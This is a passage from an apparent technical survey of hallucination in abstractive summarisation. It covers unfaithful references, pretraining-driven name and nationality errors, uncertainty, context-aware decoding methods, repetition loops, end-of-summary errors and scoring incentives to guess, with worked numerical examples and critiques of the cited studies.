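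A summariser can become more faithful just by copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether loss truncation does anything else. They sorted the training pairs by the share of the reference's words that occur in the article, divided them into four equal groups and fine-tuned a separate BART on each. These four models show how faithful a summariser becomes through copying alone. Annotators then judged summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the results included:

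| Model | Summary words found in the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Trained on the second most copied quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Goyal and Durrett's method | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Loss truncation raised faithfulness by nearly four points over ordinary training, but the model also copied more. Linear interpolation between the two quarter models gives 87.8% faithfulness at the same level of copying, compared with 87.2% for truncation. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 200 articles, so truncation did about as well as choosing references that stay close to the article's wording.

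This result gives the view some support, although Ladhak and colleagues treat it as a failure to improve on copying. A reference whose words nearly all come from the article is unlikely to contain an outside name, so selecting references by how much they copy also removes unfaithful ones. The model trained on the quarter of references with the second-most copying was more faithful than the model trained on all of them, despite having less data and copying slightly less. The choice of references evidently matters, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of their faithfulness from that of their closeness to the source.

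### Errors without a model in the references

Unfaithful references explain added information much better than they explain errors in which a summary misuses material from the article. In Maynez and colleagues' study, only 7.4% of the references misused such material, compared with between 17% and 20% of the systems' summaries. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 of BART's XSum summaries by hand and found that 40% of the errors involved this kind of misuse.

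On CNN/DailyMail, Goyal and Durrett found mistakes in 14% of the summaries from ten systems, mostly from compressing or joining sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in a hospital after a trip there. Every entity in that summary comes from the article, so a filter for unsupported names would not have prevented the error. The systems rarely added outside facts on this dataset, which supports the view that invented entities are learned from unfaithful references. But CNN/DailyMail's summaries also reword less than XSum's, and that alone would reduce errors.

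The view also does little to explain which name a model will invent. When PEGASUS summarised a story about Americans whose evacuation was too dangerous, it mentioned Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who does not appear in the article. The SpanCopy paper suggests that the model associated him with Yemen because other training articles did. If so, PEGASUS may have learned from the references to add a name, but it produced Watson's name because of his association with Yemen.

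Some invented text has no precedent in the fine-tuning data, such as the invitation to click for transfer news that PEGASUS added to dozens of summaries. Filtering the references doesn't remove every invented name either. In Nan and colleagues' experiment, 1.8% of the entities in BART's XSum summaries were still unsupported after a filter had removed every unmatched name from the training references.

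## The view that invented entities come from pretraining and the decoder's expectations

Unfaithful references can train a summariser to add a name, but they don't explain why PEGASUS added Ivan Watson's in particular. Another explanation is the decoder's own expectations. A decoder is also a language model, so it can predict the next word from the words before it, even without a source. Most of its expectations come from pretraining. When the article gives little guidance, the decoder writes the name or date that usually fits.

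In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example from BART. An article reports that the UN General Assembly re-elected Ban Ki-moon on 21 June 2011, but BART's summary puts his re-election in 2007. The article does not mention 2007, but Ban first took office that year, so the year and his name probably occurred together often in BART's training text.

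Chen and colleagues tried to repair such errors by swapping in an entity of the same type from the article. They observed that pretrained models were the most likely to invent an entity for which the article had no correct replacement, and they attributed this to expectations from pretraining. But they give no counts, and Maynez and colleagues had found that a pretrained Transformer hallucinated slightly less often than one without pretraining. Pretraining is therefore more likely to explain what a model invents than how often it does so.

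### Changing only the name

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether a person's name alone can cause a summariser to hallucinate a nationality. They collected the opening paragraphs of over nine thousand Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality, and replaced only the name with that of someone from another country. They counted an error if the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name.

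One biography describes Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France and five-time French champion over 100 metres. When his name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The decoder's expectation prevailed even though the source still clearly described him as being from France.

The table shows the share of summaries with such an error, by the origin of the inserted name. Both models were fine-tuned on XSum.

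| Model | American names | European names | Asian names | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| PEGASUS | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

The differences between countries were larger still. When BART summarised French biographies, it made the error 42% of the time with a Japanese name and 4.5% of the time with an American name. Memorised Wikipedia pages cannot be the main reason, because names from outside Wikipedia showed a similar pattern, with error rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French ones.

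To trace the errors to pretraining, Ladhak and colleagues gave the pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]" and checked which country they ranked first. BART ranked the expected country first for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of the American ones. Countries that the models predicted more accurately also tended to have higher error rates in summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS (1 would mean an identical order).

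PEGASUS made far fewer errors, which Ladhak and colleagues attribute to copying. It copied about 8.5 words at a time from the article, compared with two for BART, and a model that copies the phrase "from France" keeps the article's country. More abstractive models therefore show more of the bias in their summaries. But PEGASUS also had weaker associations to begin with, naming the expected country for only 44% of the Asian names, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from copying.

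The fine-tuning method also affects the error rate. Training only adapters, which are small layers added to an otherwise fixed network, cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, even though the model copied slightly less than after ordinary fine-tuning. ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 35.1. Training only the decoder's last layer cut the error rate to 4.6%, but it lowered ROUGE further and led to more copying. Neither method changed which nationalities the model got wrong most often.

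### Pretraining or references

The name-swap experiment best distinguishes errors caused by pretraining from errors caused by the reference summaries, because Ladhak and colleagues repeated it with the same pretrained BART and different references. Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum lowered the error rate, but the errors still followed the pretrained model's associations, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. The references seem to influence how freely a model adds details, while pretraining supplies the association between a name and a country.

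This does not hold for every kind of detail. Cao and colleagues asked where BART had learned the true facts that it added to XSum summaries. They trained two versions of BART, one on XSum and one on CNN/DailyMail, to fill in an entity missing from a summary, given the article. Many true additions had a high probability under the XSum version and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail version. Both versions started from the same pretrained network, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

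They then looked up the ten training articles most similar to each source. Entities that the XSum version strongly preferred appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail ones. For entities without such a preference, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46. BART had apparently learned many of its true additions from other BBC stories. So the decoder's expectations come partly from fine-tuning, on the articles as well as the reference summaries.

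A fuller experiment would train both pretrained and randomly initialized networks on the original XSum references and, separately, on a set without unsupported names, then test them on articles with the names swapped. Errors that remained with the cleaned references but disappeared without pretraining would point to pretraining. If cleaning the references eliminated the errors even in the pretrained network, the references would be a necessary part of the cause.

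### Uncertainty at the invented word

If a decoder falls back on its expectations when the source gives weak guidance, inventions should be more common where it is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. It is 0.69 for two equally likely words and 1.95 for seven, such as the days of the week.

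*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) tested this on image captions and on sentences written from tables, but not on summaries. Xiao and Wang labelled 400 verbs from each of four captioning models as suitable or unsuitable for the image. For a Transformer, 3% of the verbs predicted with an entropy below 0.8 were unsuitable, compared with 44% of those above 4. In the table task, annotators judged 99% of the most certain sentences faithful, compared with 41% of the least certain.

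They also trained five copies of each model to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If three copies each give 0.98 to a different one of three days, each copy is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.11, but their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.10. The difference of 0.99 measures their disagreement. This is epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what the models have failed to learn. If every copy instead splits its probability equally among the three days, the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the data. Epistemic uncertainty was the better sign of hallucination in all four captioning models, but its correlations were only between 0.27 and 0.36.

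Xiao and Wang then penalised uncertainty during beam search. In one captioning model, a strong penalty on epistemic uncertainty lowered the share of invented objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, and the captions mentioned 11% fewer objects. A strong penalty on aleatoric uncertainty often produced captions like "there is no image here to provide a caption for". In the table task, a mild penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but the share judged fluent fell from 92% to 83%. A stronger penalty erased most of the gain in faithfulness and made the sentences even less fluent.

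Uncertainty also only partly explains hallucination, as Xiao and Wang acknowledge, because a confident model can hallucinate. The Japanese athlete from France may be an example, since a strong association can make a wrong word very probable.

### Subtracting what the decoder expects

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the idea to summaries. When the summariser is uncertain, their method lowers the score of words that would be likely without any source. The score of a candidate word $y$ is

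$$\log p(y\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\,\log p(y\mid y_{<t})$$

when the entropy is at least a threshold $\tau$, and just the first term otherwise. The second probability comes from a separate language model that sees only the summary so far, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction.

Suppose the decoder has written "Judge Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds on". The article says Tuesday, but the decoder has seen more hearings on Mondays. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the entropy above the threshold, the scores are:

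| Word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.35 | 0.30 | −1.05 + 0.60 = −0.45 |
| Tuesday | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 + 1.15 = −0.05 |

The choice moves from Monday to Tuesday. The article hardly changed the probability of "Monday", whereas it tripled that of "Tuesday".

The subtraction can also promote a bad word. If the probability of an odd continuation rose from 0.0001 without the article to 0.02 with it, its score would be 0.69, higher than either day's. This is a good reason to limit the correction to uncertain steps. Applying it at every step lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%, while the limited version lowered it by 0.98%.

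van der Poel and colleagues checked the link with uncertainty on the XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. In one of their two summarisers, the average entropy was 3.11 at the first word of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported words. In the other, the averages were 4.20 and 3.81. The gap is in the expected direction, but the thresholds they chose, about 3.6 for both models, do not separate the groups well. In one model the average supported word is above the threshold, and in the other the average first unsupported word is below it.

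The correction had a tiny effect on BART. ROUGE-L stayed at 0.372, while one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. A Transformer without pretraining showed larger changes, again in opposite directions. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the score that rose because its detector was trained on XSum, but they had no human judges. The correction did lower the first words of unsupported spans by 552 places in BART's ranking, compared with 275 for supported words. However, they had tuned the method on the same 500 articles, so this is also weak evidence.

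Even a larger gain would not have shown that pretraining caused the invented entities, because the separate language model was trained on XSum articles and summaries. Subtracting its predictions therefore also subtracts whatever it learned from the reference summaries.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, made the subtraction simpler. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs one language model twice at each step, once with the document and once with only the instruction and the summary so far. It uses the scores that the model assigns before converting them to probabilities:

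$$\text{score}=(1+\alpha)\,\text{score with document}-\alpha\,\text{score without document}$$

This method does not use an entropy threshold. For greedy decoding, an $\alpha$ of 1 ranks words the same way as a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the previous formula. Shi and colleagues used a milder $\alpha$ of 0.5 for summaries, with which the decoder would still choose "Tuesday".

They tested eight models, including two sizes of FLAN-T5. The others were decoder-only. FactKB, an automatic score for factual consistency, rose for every model on both news datasets:

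| Model | CNN/DailyMail, ordinary | CNN/DailyMail, CAD | XSum, ordinary | XSum, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 76.8 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 90.4 | 93.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

ROUGE-L rose as well. Part of the benefit may have come from less random sampling rather than from countering the decoder's expectations. The ordinary summaries came from nucleus sampling, whose random draws can pick wrong words. Where the model has no clear expectation without the document, CAD with $\alpha$ at 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.67.

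A later comparison in *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) supports that suspicion. It used greedy decoding throughout, and CAD's advantage on news disappeared. The table gives AlignScore, another automatic measure of whether the source supports the output. ToFuEval is a set of dialogues to summarise by topic. The Llama 3 results come from *CoCoA*, and the Ministral 3 results come from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026).

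| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 70B | XSum, Llama 3 70B | ToFuEval, Llama 3 70B | ToFuEval, Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 85.3 | 76.7 | 68.9 |
| CAD | 91.0 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 64.6 |
| AdaCAD | 95.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 69.9 |
| CoCoA | 95.7 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 61.5 |
| NWCAD | – | – | – | 71.0 |

CAD's main weakness is that it can favor a wrong answer when the source and the model's memory agree on the right one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the document, while a wrong one rises from 0.001 to 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 1, the usual setting for question answering, the right answer keeps a weight of 0.90, but the wrong one gets 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and ranks higher. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, CAD reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 90% to 55%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the wrong answer's weight would be only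 0.35, which helps explain why CAD does less harm in summarization.

*AdaCAD* (2024) therefore sets $\alpha$ at every step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document, which measures their disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. When the predictions agree, decoding barely changes. On questions without a conflict, CAD scored about 24% lower than greedy decoding, while *AdaCAD* scored about the same as greedy decoding.

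CoCoA also takes the model's confidence into account, and it had the best AlignScore in all three Llama 3 columns. It is less clear why it works. Khandelwal and colleagues define it as a weighted mixture of the predictions with and without the document, with weights between 0 and 1. Putting all the weight on the prediction with the document gives ordinary decoding, so CoCoA never subtracts the decoder's expectations. They also say the weight moves towards the document when the two predictions conflict, but their printed formula moves it the other way. CoCoA's gains are therefore poor evidence that expectations cause hallucination.

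Tao and Agrawal propose choosing, for each token, between the model's predictions with and without the document. If the two agree and the one without the document is decisive, their method, NWCAD, uses that one. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the document, unless that prediction is nearly tied between two words, in which case it uses CoCoA. On question answering, NWCAD used CoCoA for only 1–2% of tokens. It had the best ToFuEval score on all three models they tested, although its lead over CAD on Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.04 points.

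Another approach gives the source more influence without adjusting the decoder's expectations. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the document. One version scales the bonus by how much the document changes the model's prediction. With Llama 3 8B, it reached a FactKB score of 66.9 on XSum, against 45.8 for CAD and 42.8 for AdaCAD. On a mixture of news summaries and answers to questions, human judges rated the faithfulness of a related version at 4.31 out of 5, against 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for CAD.

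The comparison did not include ordinary decoding, so the real size of the gain is unknown. A bonus for words in the source also encourages copying, which by itself makes summaries more faithful. The method did badly when the document contradicted what the model had learned. On questions whose documents had a false answer swapped in, the same version followed the document 35% of the time, compared with 87% for AdaCAD. Subtraction can evidently outweigh a strong expectation where a moderate bonus cannot.

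### Whether a true addition is an error

All these methods use the source as the only standard of accuracy, so they also discourage true details that the source leaves out, such as Mr Juncker's title and first name, which Cao and colleagues defend as useful background.

Replacing a true addition can also introduce an error. BART wrote that Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87, which was correct but not in the article. Chen and colleagues' correction method replaced 87 with 39, a number that did appear in the article.

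Cao and colleagues tried to distinguish true additions from false ones by comparing two probabilities. The prior is the probability that pretrained BART assigns to an entity based on the rest of the summary, without the article. The posterior is the probability that their fill-in model assigns when the article is also included in the input. If the article provides no evidence for an entity, the posterior should be little higher than the prior.

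False additions mostly had low prior and posterior probabilities, while true additions tended to have a high posterior, as supported entities did. To label a new entity, the classifier takes the majority label of the 20 labelled examples with the most similar probabilities, and also considers whether the entity occurs in the article. It separated true from false entities with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for word overlap alone.

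The low prior probabilities complicate the view that decoders write what they strongly expect. Many false additions were weak guesses, perhaps the best of many poor options. A method that penalises words that are highly probable without the source may miss these additions, and could instead penalise a correct title or first name that the rest of the sentence makes easy to predict.

Cao and colleagues also used the classifier in training, penalizing each entity it labelled false. The share of entities in BART's summaries that the classifier labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share it labelled true but unsupported rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. ROUGE-1 fell by half a point. The entity figures are probably too favourable because the same classifier was used in training and evaluation, but a separate factuality measure also improved, from 34.6 to 37.3.

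One argument against tolerating additions is that readers cannot check them against the article. The classifier is not yet a good substitute for that check, since it identified only 56% of the false entities when sorting entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false.

Facts learned in training also go out of date. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a document saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won. The model answered "Two", which was right until 2022. Similarly, a summariser trained on 2015 news would be correct to call Juncker the Commission's president in a story from that year, but wrong in one from 2020, after he had left office.

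Additions are also less reliable for some groups of people than for others. A model that infers nationality from names will often be right, and its correct guesses would pass as helpful background. But in BART's summaries of the altered biographies, this inference produced the wrong nationality for Asian names about ten times as often as for American names, even though every article stated the correct one.

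## The view that both failures are what an uncertain model falls back on

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model repeats itself or invents entities when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. On this view, a weak model repeats what it has already written, while a stronger one makes up something plausible. If this is right, a better model or a different decoding method may only replace repetition with invented content.

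The proposal concerns epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), not uncertainty about which of several good wordings to use. The evidence comes from decoder-only models that answered from memory. A summariser is given the source text, so the proposal may not apply to summarisation.

### Lists with more places than answers

Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 prompts to push models past the limits of their knowledge. Each prompt introduces a list of 25 items, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and ends with "1." to start the list. No list has more than 15 correct answers, so at least ten places have to hold something else or stay empty. The researchers tested four families of open models (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), mostly with greedy decoding.

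The first mention of an answer counted as correct or hallucinated. Every later mention counted as a repetition, whether the answer was true or false. Asked for 25 planets in our solar system, one model responded like this:

| Places | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Mercury to Neptune | Correct |
| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | Hallucinated |
| 14–25 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno, again and again | Repeated |

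The model then began the same list again. The five hallucinated answers are real objects that orbit the Sun, so they are milder errors than an invented name in a news summary. All twelve repeated answers are also wrong, but the labels count them only as repetitions.

Ivgi and colleagues also used 100 list questions about facts in Wikipedia, and a version of these questions with made-up names, such as a request for 25 manga by the fictitious artist Haru Tanemura. They also asked for biographies of 125 people, ranging from very famous to very obscure.

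### From repetition to invention

The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison of sizes because their developers trained them all on the same data in the same way. The larger models listed more correct answers, fewer repeated ones and more invented ones. OLMo and Llama 2 followed the same pattern.

Longer pretraining had a similar effect. Ivgi and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the model mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave fewer repeats and more correct answers, but also more invented ones.

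When the subject was fictitious, no answer could be correct. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15% of the list with new made-up answers, while larger ones filled over 30% and repeated themselves less. None of the models declined to answer.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also led to fewer repeats and more inventions on average. Llama 3 70B was an exception, as its instruction-tuned version gave fewer answers of every kind because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. About half of the answers it gave were still inventions.

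The design explains part of this pattern. Once a model runs out of correct answers for the 25 places, it can repeat less only by inventing more or stopping early. Models without instruction tuning seldom stop early, because pretraining on text cut to a fixed length does little to train them to stop. But the pattern persisted when Ivgi and colleagues no longer asked for a particular number of answers. Across the Pythia sizes, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

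Encouraging models to stop helped only some of them. With three short, complete lists as examples before each question, Llama 2 and Llama 3 changed the subject much more often, but Pythia and OLMo still invented over seven answers per list on average. Prompting instruction-tuned models to give only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more.

Raising the sampling temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but it also hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Nucleus sampling had the same effect. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that correct answers decrease because random draws skip some of them. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling misses it almost half the time. Hallucinations increase because a random draw that breaks a loop makes the model generate something new, and by then it has usually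 run out of correct answers.

A simpler account fits most of these results too. As a model gets better at predicting text, its output looks more like ordinary text, and ordinary lists seldom repeat an item. A better model would therefore avoid repeats even if it knew no more answers. Ivgi and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they created uncertainty through their choice of questions and did not measure it. They also suggest that uncertainty may not show in a model's probabilities, since a fallback can make some tokens very likely once it has begun. That would fit the high confidence Mahaut and Franzon found at the start of natural loops, but it makes the proposal harder to test.

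### The order within one output

The planets list goes from correct answers to wrong ones to repeats, and Pythia-12B followed this order in almost all of the 95 lists. Biographies followed it less strictly. When Llama 3 8B wrote about the actress Elsa Pataky, it began with mostly true statements about her career, then made false ones about her parents, and ended by repeating its own sentences.

To test the order statistically, Ivgi and colleagues gave each answer a number $f_i$, which is 3 if correct, 2 if hallucinated and 1 if repeated. They then calculated

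$$\text{ShiftScore}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbb{1}[f_{i+1}\ge f_i]$$

which is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the number does not fall. They compared the score of each list with the average score of 1,000 random reorderings. The real lists scored higher for every model and dataset, with p-values below $10^{-8}$.

This test is weaker than it appears from the p-values. In the planets list, the number falls only twice, so the score is 22/24, or 0.92, compared with about 0.67 for a random order. But the same list backwards would score 1. As printed, the formula gives a higher score when answers with the same label are grouped together, regardless of the order of the groups. The inequality is probably a misprint, since reversing it would give the planets list a score of 1.

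The comparison with random orders also has a problem. An answer counts as repeated only after an earlier mention, so a repetition can never come first in a real list, but it can in a shuffled list of labels. Real lists would therefore do better than shuffled ones even if the model picked its answers at random. However, the labelling does not force correct answers to come before invented ones, so that part of the order is a real finding.

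The drift towards repetition was gradual. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, distinct tokens typically make up 70% to 80% of the total. In biographies written by the weaker models, that share fell below 50% after about 150 tokens. It fell more slowly in those written by stronger models.

If summaries follow the same order, invented details should gather towards the end and loops should come last.

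### Errors at the end of long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, examined where in a summary unsupported content appears. They asked four language models for short and long summaries of Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries were to be 100 to 200 words, and the long ones up to 30% of the article's length, or 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest articles.

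To score a summary, they split each sentence into separate claims and used another model to rate how well the source supported each one, from 0 to 1. They then divided the summary into fifths and compared the last fifth with the average of the other four. The table shows how many points lower the last fifth scored, on a scale of 100, averaged here over the eight article lengths:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
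|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

In one place, the paper lists GPT-4o mini's scores for long summaries under Llama's name. The averages above are based on the full comparison, where Llama's scores match those in a separate breakdown by subject.

All four models were less faithful at the end of short summaries, and three were less faithful at the end of long ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse in long summaries, but on average the drop was larger there only for Llama and Qwen, by about two points. In long summaries, the drop was slightly smaller for GPT-4o mini and almost disappeared for Mistral. Position within the summary seems to matter more than total length.

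Llama's long summaries showed the same tendency on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. The largest drop among these was 12 points, for medical papers of 8,000 tokens.

Human summaries did not follow this pattern. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles with unusually long reference summaries from the same dataset. The references' scores dipped around the middle and then recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end.

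The scoring method may explain some of this difference. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. A correct sentence that draws a general conclusion from the whole article could score badly because no single passage supports it. Language models often end a summary with such a sentence, but CNN/DailyMail's bullet-point summaries seldom do.

Yang and colleagues suggest that attention moves away from the source as the output grows, so the model relies increasingly on its own text. In Llama, the attention weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, which showed little drop in long summaries, the weights for all three were similar. This is a correlation in two models, and it may not apply to BART or T5. Decoder-only models such as Llama and Mistral process the source and summary as one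 sequence, so attention to the summary reduces attention to the source. In BART and T5, cross-attention covers only the source and its weights always add up to one, so a longer summary cannot reduce their total. The decoder could still learn to give the cross-attention output little influence.

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles:

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth |
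|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Summarise 2,048-token chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Attend to only part of the input (MInference) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama fine-tuned on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Working in chunks raised the score in the last fifth by 11 points and nearly removed the drop. This fits the attention explanation, since each partial summary is short and close to its source. The other gains are less certain because the scores vary between samples. Ordinary Llama scored 0.78 in the first fifth in the main comparison and 0.74 in this one, on articles of the same length. LongWriter's summaries also averaged 3,291 words, about four times as long as Llama's.

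AdaCAD, which strengthens the influence of the source wherever it changes the model's prediction, improved the earlier parts by about 5 points but did not improve the last fifth. If the decoder's prior were the main reason for errors at the end, AdaCAD should have helped there too.

Llama and the other models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs in long summaries, especially with longer articles. Yang and colleagues excluded those outputs to make the comparison fair, so the study cannot show whether models start repeating themselves after they start inventing content.

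BART and PEGASUS also make many errors on long documents. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, fine-tuned twelve versions of the two models on scientific papers and another twelve on government reports. Three annotators checked 408 summaries sentence by sentence and found factual errors in 35% of the summaries of papers and 81% of the summaries of reports. The best version in each set still made errors in 21% and 60% of its summaries, respectively.

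A long summary has more chances to go wrong even if every sentence is equally reliable, so these rates alone do not imply that errors build up towards the end. If each sentence independently has a 15% chance of an error, a ten-sentence summary contains at least one 80% of the time. Koh and colleagues' sentence-level labels would allow a breakdown by position, but their main analysis is by model and type of error.

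### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Missing knowledge alone does not explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of stopping. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing reward guesses.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing an answer with judging one. Suppose a judge sees a mixture of answers to various questions. Half are valid answers drawn from the training text, and half are wrong answers chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting an answer if its probability exceeds $1/\min_c|E_c|$, where $E_c$ is the set of plausible wrong answers to question $c$. If $V_c$ is the set of valid answers and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of answers misjudged, the model's own error rate as a writer satisfies

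$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it accepts and how often those answers occur in the training text.

For a birthday absent from a model's training data, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, none exceeds the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects everything, including every right date, and misjudges half the mixture. Because it accepts no answers, $\delta$ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

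A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If the training text always gives a date, that model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model must therefore depart from the statistics of its training text to avoid guessing, but the likelihood loss trains it to match them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that we should expect pretraining to produce hallucinations even on error-free text, but that later training can in principle remove them.

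For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they also prove that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, a model should get at least about 20% wrong. This guarantee is only useful with a lot of data, because its correction terms lower the 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, but only to 19% with a billion.

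This reasoning applies to summarization when the reference summaries include details missing from the article. A model that matches these references will add details just as often but usually get them wrong, much as Maynez and colleagues observed on XSum. But the theorem applies to text sampled from the model's probabilities, so greedy decoding and beam search may avoid some of these guesses.

The argument does not explain loops, because people rarely write the same sentence five times in a row, and a model that matched its training text would rarely do so either. The argument does fit the simpler account of Ivgi and colleagues' results, in which a better model of ordinary text stops looping but still guesses.

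Kalai and colleagues also argue that scoring encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has a probability greater than $t$ of being right. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

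Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, even with no penalty for errors. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

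ROUGE also rewards guesses, as a short calculation shows. If a summary of $a$ words shares $m$ words with a reference of $b$ words, its ROUGE-1 is $2m/(a+b)$. Adding a word that has probability $q$ of matching raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+q)}{a+b+1}>\frac{2m}{a+b},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{m}{a+b}$$

A word is worth adding if its chance of being in the reference is more than half the current ROUGE-1 score. At a score of 0.45, which is typical for BART on XSum, that chance must be more than 22.5%.

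Even a wrong guess can raise a summary's ROUGE score. Suppose the reference is "Judge Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds on Tuesday". A summary that leaves out only the last two words has a ROUGE-1 of 0.90. One that ends with "on Thursday" instead has 0.91, because "on" matches. Choosing models and checkpoints by ROUGE therefore favours those that guess.

### With the source in front of the model

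A summarisation model seldom needs to recall facts from training, because the article usually supplies them. If an article gives the day of a hearing, for example, the model lacks that fact only if it fails to use the text. Ivgi and colleagues leave faithfulness to a given text to future work.

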